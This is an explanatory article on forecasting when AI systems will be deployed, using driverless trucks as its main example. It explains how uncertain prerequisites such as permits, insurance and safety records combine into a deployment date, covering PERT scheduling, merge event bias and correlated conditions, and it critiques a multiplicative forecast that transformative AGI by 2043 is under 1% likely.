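# How uncertainty about prerequisites shapes forecasts of when AI will be deployed

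## What must be in place before an AI system is deployed

Forecasts of AI deployment estimate when people will put an AI system to real use, which can be years after the system is first able to do the task. A company with a truck that can drive itself still needs evidence that the truck drives safely, permission to run it on public roads, a price that customers will pay, and someone to take responsibility for the damage when it crashes. Nobody knows in advance when each of these conditions will be met, so a forecaster who studies only the technology can correctly predict when it will work and still misjudge by years when it will be used.

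A deployment milestone is a dated, checkable event in which an AI system is in real use at a stated scale. A prerequisite is a condition that must hold before the milestone can happen. The last prerequisite to be met, which forecasters can call the binding prerequisite, determines when the milestone happens.

Whether a forecast has come true can depend on how its milestone is worded. In July 2026 the American company Aurora Innovation launched its second generation of driverless trucks on the route from Dallas to Houston. Lockridge (2026), in *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight*, reported that nobody sits behind the wheel, but that a member of the roadside-assistance team may ride in the rear seat on some trips. A forecast of "freight with no one at the wheel" had therefore come true by then, but one of "no human on board on any trip" had not.

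### Capability, deployment and transformation

Most published forecasts of advanced AI concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people can. In a review of these forecasts for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, separate three stages:

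- Capability existence: the first time a system with the given ability exists, probably inside the company that developed it.
- Operational deployment: the point at which widely used products or workflows include that ability, but before any broad effect on society.
- Societal transformation onset: the point at which AI begins to have measurable effects, at a significant scale, on productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states.

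A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. In surveys, AI researchers expect the full automation of labour to come decades after machines become able to do the work.

The length of the gaps between stages is disputed. American factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into sector-wide productivity gains, whereas ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. Sarma and colleagues warn against assuming that future gaps will be as long as past ones, because software spreads through the cloud almost at once and a capable enough system might help with its own deployment. This seems right for chatbots but less clearly so for self-driving trucks, which can receive new software overnight but still need permits.

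Deployment milestones belong to the middle stage, though they can be much smaller than "widely used". A single route with paying customers counts as one if the forecaster names it beforehand.

### The usual prerequisites

The conditions that recur across industries are capability, a reliability record, legal permission, an acceptable cost, liability and insurance, infrastructure, and user acceptance. Self-driving trucks offer an example of each.

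Capability is the plainest. On Interstate 45 in Texas, according to Financial Express' *Driverless 18-wheelers are hitting US roads*, one driverless truck changed lanes to leave more room for a truck on the shoulder. (The trucks cannot yet sound their own horns.)

A reliability record is the accumulated evidence, from use or testing, that a system fails no more often than a stated rate. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) sets out rules from April 2026 under which the maker of a heavy driverless truck must complete 500,000 miles of testing with a safety driver and another 500,000 without one before it can apply to deploy commercially. The maker must also submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door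 to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) points out that the department must also find that the truck poses no "unreasonable risk", a term the rules do not define. A forecaster therefore has to guess how the department will judge the risk as well as when the testing miles will be completed.

Legal permission can depend on rules that have little to do with driving. Land Line's *FMCSA exemption gives driverless trucks a green light* explains that federal rules require the driver of a truck stopped on a highway to set out warning devices within ten minutes, two of them about 100 feet away. A truck with nobody aboard cannot comply. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) refused Waymo and Aurora an exemption in December 2024. Aurora sued, then dropped the suit in 2025. Since 7 October 2026, an exemption has allowed qualifying trucks to use flashing beacons on the cab instead. It expires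 in October 2031, so a company that meets this prerequisite now may not meet it later.

Permission also varies by place. Aurora put driverless trucks on public roads outside California in May 2025. Popa (2026), in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*, reported that California still banned even testing autonomous vehicles over 10,000 pounds at that time, and that it issued its first test permits for such trucks in August 2026, with a safety driver still required. For more than a year, trucks with the same capability were allowed in one state and banned in another.

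Cost often matters more for a large deployment than for a first one. Aurora's new hardware costs at least 50% less than the previous generation, and trucking firms expect driverless trucks to compete with conventional ones on cost by 2028, according to Financial Express. Aurora was hauling freight commercially well before 2028. Forecasters can therefore nearly ignore cost parity when predicting the first paying load, but they have to consider it if they are predicting when driverless trucks will carry a tenth of all long-haul freight.

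California requires manufacturers to prove that they could pay damages if a court awarded them. Covington lists insurance, self-insurance and a surety bond as the acceptable forms of proof. The main infrastructure needed is a place to build the trucks. Aurora relies on a partner, Roush, which installs the hardware at a dedicated plant and aims to reach a rate of 1,000 trucks a year by the end of 2026.

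Acceptance is the hardest prerequisite to pin down, because it is easy to ask the wrong people. Land Line's *Expect to see more driverless trucks in 2027* reports that more than 60% of Americans say they are afraid of self-driving vehicles, but this fear has not stopped the fleets from growing. A truck maker had more effect. After its 2025 launch, Aurora put an observer in the driver's seat of its trucks because Paccar asked it to. Paccar and Volvo had still not fully approved running without an observer in July 2026, according to FreightWaves' *Aurora races toward scale with new driverless hardware*.

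### Stating a date as a distribution

No one can name the day on which a regulator will issue a permit, but a forecaster can say how likely the permit is to have come by various dates. A forecast distribution is the probability that a forecaster gives to each possible date of an event, including the chance that it never happens. Adding those probabilities from the earliest date onward gives a rising curve, usually written F(t): the chance that the event has happened by time t. Suppose that at the end of 2026 a forecaster gives these chances for a permit:

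| By the end of | Chance that the permit has come |
|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% |
| 2028 | 25% |
| 2030 | 50% |
| 2036 | 75% |
| ever | 85% |

Reading the table from right to left gives the percentiles. The 10th percentile is the end of 2027 and the 25th is the end of 2028. The 50th percentile, or median, is the end of 2030, four years away. The forecaster gives the event an even chance of having happened by then. The distribution is much more spread out after the median than before it. The probability takes two years to rise from 25% to 50%, and another six to reach 75%. Forecasts of new technology often have this shape because there is a limit to how soon something can happen, but it can be delayed almost indefinitely.

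The table stops at 85% because this forecaster sees a 15% chance that the permit never comes, so the forecast has no 90th percentile. It also has no average date, because "never" can't be averaged with dates. The median still exists if the chance of "never" is below one half, which is a good reason to report medians.

A lawsuit in California shows why a forecast might include some chance that deployment never happens. According to Popa, the truckers' union Teamsters California sued on 5 August 2026, days before the first test permits were issued, asking a court to repeal the rules that allow them. The union argues that the state's motor-vehicle department sidestepped requirements to study the economic impact of driverless heavy trucks and failed to weigh the risk to other road users properly. Better driving software would do little to resolve the procedural complaint. If the court repealed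 the rules, the department could write new ones, but a forecaster would have to move a good deal of probability to later dates and some to "never".

### The case for a wide range

In *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) argues that such a distribution should be very wide for advanced AI in general, and that forecasters should present the whole range instead of a single year. His first reason is that well-informed people disagree by decades, so anyone with a narrow range has to assume that most of the others are mistaken. His second is that many of these people individually hold wide distributions.

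Ord's best example is Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027* and a leading voice for early dates. Kokotajlo forecasts when there will be a system at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His most likely single year is 2028, yet he gives only a 27% chance that such a system will exist by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval (from the 10th to the 90th percentile) runs from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord notes that if this forecast is shortened to "four years", almost everyone will hear "between three and five". Ord's own median, for AI powerful enough to transform the world, is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 years to 100 years.

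Some of the disagreement is about what to forecast, which weakens the argument from disagreement. Kokotajlo's question is about ability. Ord's own threshold includes an effect on the world, a doubling in the rate of scientific and technological progress. AI researchers in a survey that Ord also cites were asked when machines could do every task better *and more cheaply* than people, so their answers depend on cost too. Pooling forecasts of these different things would give a wide range even if everyone agreed about the facts. But Ord also compares 2023 forecasts by Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil, who all answered the same question, about AI systems able to replace 99% of current fully remote jobs. Their medians differed greatly, and each of the three distributions was broad. Three people are a small sample, but the width does not seem to come only from loose definitions.

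Forecasters are still strongly tempted to give a single number. For example, the summary of a July 2026 interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, lists "the case for 'broad timelines'" directly above the view that transformative AI is "likely a decade away".

Forecasters can still be precise about some deployments. Aurora planned to have 200 driverless trucks by the end of 2026, and someone who knows the company's order book can reasonably be confident about whether it will.

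### Conditional and all-things-considered forecasts

A conditional forecast assumes that some other event has happened or that some condition holds. An all-things-considered forecast makes no such assumption and weighs every possibility by its probability. Suppose a forecaster gives driverless freight in California a 40% chance of starting by the end of 2029 if the rules survive the Teamsters' suit, and 5% if the court repeals them. Suppose also that the rules have a 75% chance of surviving. The all-things-considered chance is then

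0.75 × 40% + 0.25 × 5% ≈ 31%.

Neither 40% nor 31% is wrong, but a reader who mistakes the first for the second will expect the trucks too soon. The chance of "never" can cause the same confusion. If the forecaster in the table above considers only the cases in which the permit comes, every figure must be divided by 0.85. The chance by the end of 2030 then rises from 50% to 59%, and the median moves from the end of 2030 to about May 2030.

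Sarma and colleagues would like to see more conditional forecasts, because a decision-maker cannot learn from a bare "20 percent" which actions would change it. Their own review is partly conditional. They say it largely assumes that investment and technical improvement will continue, and they do not develop the case of prolonged stagnation. Other forecasts leave their conditions unstated. Aurora, for example, expects 30,000 trucks on American highways by 2030. That target makes sense as a forecast of what happens if regulators, insurers, truck makers and factories all keep pace, but not as a median.

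Forecasts of what could happen "as fast as technically feasible" leave out several prerequisites by assuming no wait for permits, insurers or hesitant customers. It is less obvious whether they also leave out the reliability record. A legislature could waive the million test miles, but nobody can find out how rarely a truck crashes without a great deal of driving, on the road or in simulation. Two forecasters who agree on every fact may still give different dates, because one counts testing as a technical step and the other counts it as a regulatory one. Either way, the result is close to an earliest plausible date, and an all-things-considered forecast would also have to account for the omitted prerequisites.

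### A freight service with four prerequisites

Suppose a company wants to run freight trucks with no human on board, on one route, in a state where nobody has yet done so. It needs trucks that can drive the route, a safety record that the regulator accepts, permits, and insurance. A forecaster's median estimate for each is four years from now, meaning each has a 50% chance of being in place by then. The company can start on the day the last of the four is in place.

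The dates are invented, but the list is close to California's requirements. The example treats cost, truck supply and customer willingness as settled, so any date derived from it is a conditional forecast.

The median for the service is later than four years, unless it is certain that in four years the company will have either all four things or none of them. In that case the median for the service is also four years.

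## How several uncertain dates combine into one

Each of the four prerequisites in the freight example has an even chance of being in place four years from now. If they are independent, so that news about one does not change the odds for the others, the chance that all four are in place by then is

½ × ½ × ½ × ½ = 1/16 = 6.25%.

The service will therefore probably miss a forecast of year four by a wide margin. Independence is the simplest case to calculate, but real prerequisites are often linked, which usually makes the miss smaller. The median date for the service also depends on how long each prerequisite might take if it is still missing after four years, and on whether the company can pursue all four at once.

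### When every condition must hold

Suppose the company can work on everything in parallel. The service can start by time t only if every prerequisite is in place by t, so its date is the latest of the four. Write F₁(t) for the chance that the first prerequisite is in place by time t, and so on. Independent chances multiply, which gives the service's own distribution:

F(t) = F₁(t) × F₂(t) × F₃(t) × F₄(t).

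Finding the median takes the whole curve for each prerequisite, and so far the example has fixed only one point on it. A simple choice is the exponential distribution, under which a prerequisite that is still missing is as likely to arrive next month as in any other month. With a median of four years, the chance that it is still missing halves every four years: 50% after four years, 25% after eight, 12.5% after twelve. In symbols, each prerequisite has F₁(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/4). The median for the service then follows in four steps:

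1. All four curves are the same, so F(t) = (1 − 2^(−t/4))⁴.
2. At the median this equals ½. Taking the fourth root of both sides gives 1 − 2^(−t/4) = 0.841.
3. So 2^(−t/4) = 0.159.
4. Taking logarithms to base 2, t = 4 × log₂(1/0.159) = 4 × 2.65 ≈ 10.6 years.

With two prerequisites, step 2 uses a square root and the answer is 7.1 years. With three, it uses a cube root and the answer is 9.1 years. The second prerequisite adds about three years, the third adds two, and the fourth adds one and a half.

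| Years from now | Chance that a given prerequisite is in place | Chance that all four are |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 6% |
| 8 | 75% | 32% |
| 12 | 88% | 59% |
| 16 | 94% | 77% |
| 20 | 97% | 88% |

Much of the delay comes from the exponential curve's long tail. Step 2 holds for a curve of any shape. With four independent prerequisites that share one distribution, the median for the service is the date by which each prerequisite has an 84% chance of being in place. If the forecaster instead used a bell curve centred on year four with a standard deviation of one year, the median for the service would be year five. The forecaster therefore needs to consider how late each prerequisite could plausibly be as carefully as its median. The exponential also overstates the chance of early arrival. It gives each prerequisite a 16% chance of arriving within a year, which is hard to believe for a safety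 record that takes a million test miles.

Forecasting from the latest prerequisite alone causes the largest error when several prerequisites have similar dates. If three of the four had medians of one year and the permits had a median of four, the service would have a median of 4.7 years, so a forecast based only on the permits would be about 0.7 years too early.

### When steps follow one another

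Some prerequisites must be met one after another, so their durations add up. In California, for example, the maker of a heavy driverless truck must finish its test miles before it can apply to deploy.

Average durations always add, and if the steps are independent, so do their variances (the squares of their standard deviations). Medians generally don't add, because delays are lopsided. A step that should take a year can finish at most a year early, but it can finish five years late.

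In *PERT 21*, Trietsch and Baker (2011) find that task times in records from many kinds of project fit a lognormal distribution, meaning that the logarithm of the duration follows a bell curve. The lognormal distribution rises quickly and has a long tail toward longer durations. The standard deviation of task times in these records was typically about as large as the average, and sometimes more than twice as large.

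Take three steps of this kind: testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and the regulator's decision. Suppose each has a median of one year and a standard deviation equal to its average. (The one-year medians are invented.) For a lognormal duration, the average is the median multiplied by √(1 + c²), where c is the standard deviation divided by the average. Here c = 1, so:

- Each step has an average of 1 × √2 = 1.41 years and a variance of 1.41² = 2.
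- The three together have an average of 4.24 years and a variance of 6, so their standard deviation is 2.45 years.
- For the total, c = 2.45/4.24 = 0.58.
- The total is itself roughly lognormal, so its median is about 4.24/√(1 + 0.58²) ≈ 3.7 years.

The last step of the calculation uses the Fenton–Wilkinson approximation, a standard engineering shortcut that is accurate enough here. Adding the three medians gives three years, but the company has only about a 35% chance of finishing by then. If it could run the three steps at the same time, the median would be about two years.

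Most real plans mix the two patterns. The company can negotiate with insurers while its trucks are still logging test miles, so insurance is one chain of steps and the safety record and permits are another. The forecaster adds the durations along each chain and then uses the latest finish date.

### When any one route is enough

To meet California's liability requirement, a company needs only one of insurance, self-insurance and a surety bond, so the date for this prerequisite is the earliest of the three. It is still missing at time t only if every route has failed so far. For independent routes,

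F(t) = 1 − (1 − F₁(t)) × (1 − F₂(t)) × …

If any one of several routes is enough, and the wait for each is exponential with a median of four years, the median wait is two years with two routes and one year with four. If the company instead needed all four, the median would be 10.6 years with the waits running in parallel and about 21 years with each starting only after the previous one ended. A forecaster who estimates every wait correctly but misjudges how they combine can therefore be wrong by two decades.

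In the freight example, a second independent route to insurance, also with a median of four years, lowers the median for the service from 10.6 years to 9.4. The reduction is modest because the company still has to wait for the other three prerequisites.

Broader wording can also give a milestone more ways to be met. "Driverless freight on this road" depends on one state's regulator, while "driverless freight somewhere in the United States" needs only one company and one state to be ready. This is one reason the broader milestone was met in Texas while California still banned testing.

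### Conditions that may never hold

So far every prerequisite has been certain to arrive eventually. Suppose instead that each has a 10% chance of never arriving, while its median stays at four years. If the service needs all four, the chance that it never starts is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

To keep the median at four years, a prerequisite that does arrive must now come slightly sooner, with a median wait of 3.4 years. Each curve becomes 0.9 × (1 − 2^(−t/3.4)), and multiplying the four curves together gives the right-hand column below.

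| Chance that the service has started | Years, if every prerequisite comes eventually | Years, with a 10% chance of "never" on each |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 7.1 | 7.6 |
| 50% | 10.6 | 13.4 |
| 60% | 12.2 | 18.8 |
| 65% | 13.2 | 29.9 |
| 75% | 15.4 | not reached |

The early part of the forecast hardly changes, but the median moves by almost three years, and the upper percentiles move later until they no longer have a date. Two forecasters could agree closely about the next seven years and still disagree about whether the service is likely to exist in thirty years.

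If the four-year medians covered only the cases in which each prerequisite arrives, each curve would be 0.9 × (1 − 2^(−t/4)), and the median for the service would be 15.7 years instead of 13.4. If the chance of "never" rises above 16% for each of the four prerequisites, the chance that the service ever starts falls below one half, so it has no median date.

Alternative routes help most against this kind of failure. If the company has two independent routes to insurance, each with a 10% chance of never working out, the chance that both fail is 1%.

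### What project schedulers found

The US Navy faced this problem in the 1950s while building the Polaris missile. Its planners thought the programme might contain 5,000 events, many of which could not happen until several others had. The Navy Special Projects Office's *Program Evaluation Research Task Summary Report Phase 1* (1958) set out a scheduling method that became known as PERT (Program Evaluation and Review Technique).

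The planners asked engineers for an optimistic time a, a most likely time m and a pessimistic time b for each task. They estimated the task's average time as (a + 4m + b)/6 and its standard deviation as (b − a)/6, then added the averages along each chain of tasks. Where two chains met, they kept the larger total and ignored the other. In the report's worked example, one event has to wait for a chain that averages 58 weeks and another that averages 85, so the planners used 85. The longest chain through the whole programme is called the "critical path", and its length is the forecast.

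Taking the latest of the prerequisites' average dates gives a forecast that is too early, because the average of the later of two dates is later than either average. *M-PERT* (Ballesteros-Pérez, 2017) explains this with dice. One die averages 3.5, but the higher of two dice averages about 4.5, and the highest of four about 5.2. Schedulers call this error merge event bias because it arises where chains of tasks merge.

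The Navy team knew that PERT underestimates how long parallel tasks take to all be finished. In their report's example, two parallel tasks each take a year on average, with a standard deviation of one month. Both are finished after about twelve and a half months on average, but PERT estimates twelve. The team's "very rough guess" was that the method might be off by a couple of months. They kept it anyway, partly because the exact calculation was too much for the computers they wanted to use.

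Clark (1961), in *The Greatest of a Finite Set of Random Variables*, supplied formulas for the correction. Take two independent dates that follow bell curves with averages μ₁ and μ₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂. Let s = √(σ₁² + σ₂²) and α = (μ₁ − μ₂)/s. The average of the later date is

μ₁Φ(α) + μ₂Φ(−α) + sφ(α),

where Φ is the cumulative curve of the standard bell curve and φ is its height. Φ(α) is the chance that the first date is the later one, so the first two terms weight each average by how often its date decides the outcome. The last term is an extra delay, which grows with the uncertainty and shrinks as the two averages move apart. For the Navy's two tasks, s is 1.41 months and α is 0, so the answer is 6 + 6 + 1.41 × 0.399 = 12.56 months. With more than two dates Clark could offer only approximations.

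Instead of using formulas, Van Slyke (1963), in *Monte Carlo Methods and the PERT Problem*, simulated each project 10,000 times with random durations. For parallel paths that each averaged 10 time units with a standard deviation of 1, PERT gives 10 however many paths there are. The simulated average was 10.55 with two paths, 10.86 with three, 11.24 with five and 11.65 with ten, so the PERT date was between 5% and 14% too early. But when he paired a path averaging 10 with one averaging 8, the simulated average exceeded PERT's estimate by only 0.04. The error was also small on a larger sample network, where PERT gave 66 and the simulation gave 67.

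Errors get larger when the durations are more uncertain. Ellwein (1966), in *A Study and Analysis of the Stochastic Model and Assumptions*, worked through a small network in which every task had an average duration of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The longest path had three tasks and the other two paths had two each, so PERT gave an expected finish time of 3. Clark's method gave 3.48, which makes the PERT date 14% too early even though the critical path was 50% longer than the others. Clark's method also lowered the estimated chance of finishing by time 3.25 from 56% to 44%. In an example from the Project Management Institute's *Project schedule risk analysis*, three merging paths take 24 days on average, but PERT gives 21 days and a schedule that ignores uncertainty gives 17.

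The error is much larger in the worst cases. Sullivan and Hayya (1978), in *Alternatives to PERT for stochastic network analysis*, cite a network devised by Hartley and Wortham for which the PERT date is too early by 172%. Presumably that is a percentage of the PERT estimate, so the true average would be about 2.7 times as long. Klingel (1966), in *Bias in Pert Project Completion Time Calculations for a Real Network*, describes a real project with a large error. Its manager would have thought the chances of finishing on time were very good when they were very poor.

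The fullest early review of PERT was MacCrimmon and Ryavec's *An Analytical Study of the PERT Assumptions* (1964), written at RAND for the US Air Force. As Ballesteros-Pérez summarises it, they found that when no path is clearly longer than all the others, PERT's date is too early and its estimate of the spread is too wide. They also found that the shape of each task's distribution makes little difference once its average and standard deviation are right. Sullivan and Hayya quote them as finding errors in the expected time of up to 33% in extreme cases and below 5% or 10% in realistic ones. But those figures seem to describe errors in estimating single tasks, so they are not a good guide to the size of merge event bias.

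Deployment forecasts are far more uncertain than the Navy's two tasks, so their errors can be much larger than 5% to 15%. In the freight example, each wait averages 5.8 years, with an equally large standard deviation. A PERT planner would forecast 5.8 years for the service, but the latest date is on average 12 years away.

Van Slyke also objected that the idea of a critical path suggests a project has only one. He proposed recording the share of simulated runs in which each task falls on the longest path. In one of his small networks, the task with the highest share, 72%, was not on PERT's critical path. In the freight example, each of the four prerequisites has a 25% chance of being the binding one, so anyone who names one today as the bottleneck has a 75% chance of being wrong.

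### Where the arithmetic goes wrong

The formulas require prerequisites defined clearly enough that people can agree on the date each one is met. The Navy team complained that its existing milestones used words such as "evaluate" and "test", and that the Navy and its contractors understood "successful test" differently. California's requirement that a truck pose no "unreasonable risk" has the same problem. Two people can each give a 50% chance that such a prerequisite will be met by year four while picturing different events, and multiplying their numbers does not give a date for either event.

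Double counting makes forecasts too late. The freight example lists the regulator's acceptance of a safety record and the permits as separate conditions. If the regulator issues the permits as soon as it accepts the record, these are a single condition, and the median should be 9.1 years instead of 10.6. Double counting is harder to spot when one estimate already includes another condition. A forecaster who estimates four years for the permits has probably allowed for the time it takes to build the record, so multiplying by a separate chance for the record counts that delay twice.

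Splitting a prerequisite into parts can distort a forecast in a similar way. Suppose a forecaster splits "permits" into a state permit and a federal exemption. If the permits as a whole have a 50% chance by year four, and the two parts are independent and equally likely, each part must have a 71% chance by then. People asked about each part separately may well say 50% again, which makes the forecast later only because the list is longer. PERT had a similar problem. Ellwein describes Healy's objection that dividing one task into two changes the calculated spread even when the work is the same.

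Leaving out a prerequisite makes the forecast too early. Adding truck supply to the freight example as a fifth prerequisite, with a median of four years, would move the overall median to 11.8 years. Leaving out an alternative route makes the forecast too late, as the second way of getting insurance showed. Routes are probably easier to miss, because a rule usually states what it requires, whereas a company may invent a way around it only after its first plan fails. The Navy team did allow for alternative routes, noting that when a project pursues several and drops the rest once one succeeds, the planner should use the shortest time instead of the longest.

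They were less sure what to do about outright failure. Engineers were to leave "acts of God" out of their pessimistic estimates, which the Navy defined to include the failure of a research project that every expert had expected to succeed. Engineers could instead have been asked for a time assuming success and a probability of success, an alternative the report described as "deserving serious consideration". This is the same as giving each prerequisite a chance of never being met.

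The product rule also assumes that a prerequisite, once met, stays met. If a company got insurance only in 2032, after the federal beacon exemption had expired, it would have met every prerequisite at some point but perhaps never all of them at once.

Combining dates correctly doesn't make up for optimistic estimates. Trietsch and Baker compared the original estimates with the actual times for nine projects. They used total working time, as if each project had been a single chain of tasks, so merge event bias played no part. If managers had set deadlines that had a 90% chance of being met according to PERT, eight of the nine projects would have missed them. The independence assumption was partly to blame, but the main cause was that people had consistently underestimated how long the tasks would take.

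## When prerequisites are linked, and the dispute over multiplying probabilities

The 6.25% chance in the freight example assumes that the four prerequisites have nothing to do with one another. Suppose instead that driverless trucks face one of two futures, which a forecaster considers equally likely. In the favourable future, the technology improves quickly, no terrible crash turns the public against it, and each prerequisite has a 90% chance of being in place by the end of 2030. In the unfavourable future, each has a 10% chance. Each prerequisite still has a 50% chance overall. If the four are independent within each future, the chance of all four is

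½ × 0.9⁴ + ½ × 0.1⁴ ≈ 33%.

The 33% is five times the earlier answer, although the forecaster has not changed the estimate for any single prerequisite. Almost all of it comes from the favourable future, in which the four prerequisites tend to arrive together.

A forecaster can reach the same figure by taking the prerequisites one at a time. The first has a 50% chance. If it is in place, the favourable future is 90% likely, so the second has a chance of 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 10% = 82%. By the same reasoning, the third has a chance of 89% and the fourth 90% if the earlier ones are in place, and 0.5 × 0.82 × 0.89 × 0.90 is again about 33%. Multiplication therefore works for linked prerequisites, provided the forecaster uses these conditional probabilities rather than 50% for each.

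With perfect dependence, all four prerequisites arrive on the same day. The chance that they have all arrived by year four is then 50%, and the median for the freight service falls from 10.6 years to 4.

Links instead lower the chance of success when any one of several routes is enough. Four independent routes with a 50% chance each give a 94% chance that at least one works. If the routes depend on the two futures above, the chance is only 67%, because in the unfavourable future they tend to fail together. For example, a second potential insurer helps little if the same crash would make both refuse cover.

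### Where the links come from

One technical advance can help meet several prerequisites. Software that recognises pedestrians more reliably makes the truck more capable, improves its safety record, and should make it cheaper to insure. This kind of link raises the chance that all the prerequisites are met by a given date.

Accidents also link prerequisites. After a fatal crash, the safety record is worse, the regulator may suspend the permits, and the insurer may withdraw. If the individual chances stay fixed, this link raises the probability that all the prerequisites are met. For example, if each prerequisite fails half the time, the company is more likely to have them all when the failures coincide than when they occur in different scenarios. But a forecaster who had forgotten about accidents should first lower every individual chance, which could easily outweigh the benefit of the link.

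Money and effort tend to go to whatever is delaying a launch. Suppose a company divides a fixed amount of effort equally among the prerequisites it still lacks, and each one's chance of arriving in a given month is proportional to the effort spent on it. If the median time for each prerequisite is still four years, the chance of having all four within four years rises from 6% to 16%, and the median time until the service launches falls from 10.6 years to 7.0. The real effect is probably smaller, since a regulator doesn't work faster when a company has more engineers available.

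A tight budget can also lower the joint probability. If a company can afford to meet only one of two prerequisites by 2030, and is equally likely to choose either, each has a 50% chance of being met but the chance of both is zero. A strict regulator can also move the dates of two prerequisites in opposite directions, by demanding extra test miles that delay the permit but give insurers a better record to judge. Links that raise the joint probability are probably more common in AI deployment, but a forecaster should not assume that every link does so.

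### A model with one shared factor

The two-futures example is easy to calculate but crude. A one-factor model replaces the two futures with a continuous range. It gives each prerequisite a score made of a shared part M, which stands for general conditions such as investment and public trust, and a separate part Z, which stands for that prerequisite's own luck:

score = √ρ × M + √(1 − ρ) × Z.

M and each Z are independent draws from the standard bell curve, and ρ is the correlation between the scores of any two prerequisites. The forecaster converts each score into a date using the forecast distribution for that prerequisite. A score in the lowest tenth of the bell curve, for example, gives a date in the earliest tenth of the forecast. This leaves the individual forecasts unchanged. To simulate the freight service, the forecaster draws M once and Z four times, converts the four scores into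 dates, records the latest date, and repeats this thousands of times.

| Correlation ρ | Chance of a second prerequisite by year 4 if a first is in place by then | Chance of all four by year 4 | Median for the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 6% | 10.6 years |
| 0.25 | 58% | 13% | 9.6 years |
| 0.5 | 67% | 20% | 8.3 years |
| 0.75 | 77% | 29% | 6.9 years |
| 1 | 100% | 50% | 4 years |

A forecaster can use the second column to choose ρ without data on past correlations. They can imagine that the permits came through by year four, then estimate how likely it is that the insurance did by then too. If the answer is about two in three, the correlation is about 0.5. Even with this moderate correlation, the median for the service is more than twice the median for each prerequisite, so the delay is still too large to ignore.

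The model assumes that every pair of prerequisites is equally linked, but a crash would link the record, the permits and the insurance more closely to one another than to truck supply. With bell curves, the model also tends to understate how often all four go very badly at once. A forecaster who worries about a single disaster that would stop all four should add it as a separate scenario.

### A forecast built from ten steps

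The best-known AI forecast made by multiplying probabilities is *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), an entry to an essay contest run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The forecast is about AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders listed ten steps and estimated the chance of each, assuming all the earlier ones had succeeded.

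| Step | Chance, given the earlier steps | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People invent the necessary algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AI systems can learn faster than humans do | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| People invent cheap, good robots and build them at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
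| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
| Delays caused by AI itself do not derail it | 90% | 0.67% |
| Wars do not derail it | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% | 0.42% |
| Severe depressions do not derail it | 95% | 0.40% |

The figure is low partly because the standard is demanding. A system that could do all office work cheaply but could not fix a sink would not count, so robots are a real requirement.

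A comment in the forum discussion of *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* criticized the paper's case as needlessly conjunctive, meaning that it requires too many things to go right separately. The commenter compared the method to giving a 1 in 32 chance that the sum of five bell-curve variables will be above average, on the grounds that each variable would have to be above its own average. The true chance is one half, since a high value on one variable can make up for a low value on another. Similarly, much better algorithms might make up for expensive chips.

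One of the pair replied that they had multiplied conditional probabilities, and that some of their unconditional probabilities would be far lower. This answers the charge that they ignored links between the steps, but it does not fully answer the point about compensation. If a step can fail without stopping the outcome, multiplying by its probability gives too low a result, however carefully the forecaster conditions that probability. The commenter partly withdrew the objection about running costs after noticing that the essay considers algorithms much more efficient than the brain.

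They also disagreed about the 40% for learning speed. The commenter argued that humans learn most physical skills within ten years and that developers can run tens of thousands of copies of an AI system in parallel, which should cut the time at least tenfold. The reply was that simulations are imperfect and real-world feedback is slow and expensive, which is why companies developing self-driving cars had to put fleets on the road, and that learning time matters more the later the algorithms arrive, because less of the period to 2043 is left. Any list of yes-or-no steps with a shared deadline has the weakness that it ignores when each step is completed. Algorithms invented in 2028 and in 2042 both count as a success at the first step, but the second step is much less likely to be completed in time if they arrive in 2042.

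Deciding what to condition on is also hard. In another reply in the same discussion, one of the pair objected to assuming that AGI would speed up the building of the chip factories and power plants needed to train it. They instead conditioned on its likely predecessors, such as narrower AI systems or expensive human-level ones. That seems right for the first AGI, but less so for the later growth in production that would make AGI cheap and widespread, because an expensive early AGI could contribute to that growth.

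The reply also claimed that the small product comes precisely from uncertainty about the future, since the individual estimates range only from 16% to 95%. But anyone unsure of a whole view of AI is unsure about several steps at once, as in the two-futures example. Suppose someone gives 90% credence to the essay's numbers and 10% to a more optimistic view, on which each of the first five steps has a 90% chance and the other five are unchanged. The optimistic view gives 22%, so the overall estimate is

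0.9 × 0.4% + 0.1 × 22% ≈ 2.6%.

A small amount of doubt about the whole approach therefore raises the answer more than sixfold.

By late 2026 none of the ten steps had a final answer, but events since the essay bear on several of them:

- **Algorithms.** The pair were writing in the year GPT-4 came out. AI systems are now far more capable, so 60% looks low. (The reply called higher forecasts "completely reasonable" even then.)
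- **Learning speed.** The reply complained that self-driving systems were learning more slowly than human teenagers. Driverless trucks now haul freight in Texas, although their makers got there through years of real driving, much as the reply would suggest.
- **Running costs.** It has become much cheaper to run a model of any given ability since 2023. The step requires this for nearly all human work, though, which is a much harder test.
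- **Robots, chips and power.** There is less to go on here, since driverless trucks are only one kind of robot and have yet to match conventional trucks on cost.
- **Derailment.** Nothing on the list had derailed AI development by December 2026. Rules such as California's former ban on testing heavy driverless trucks caused only local delays.

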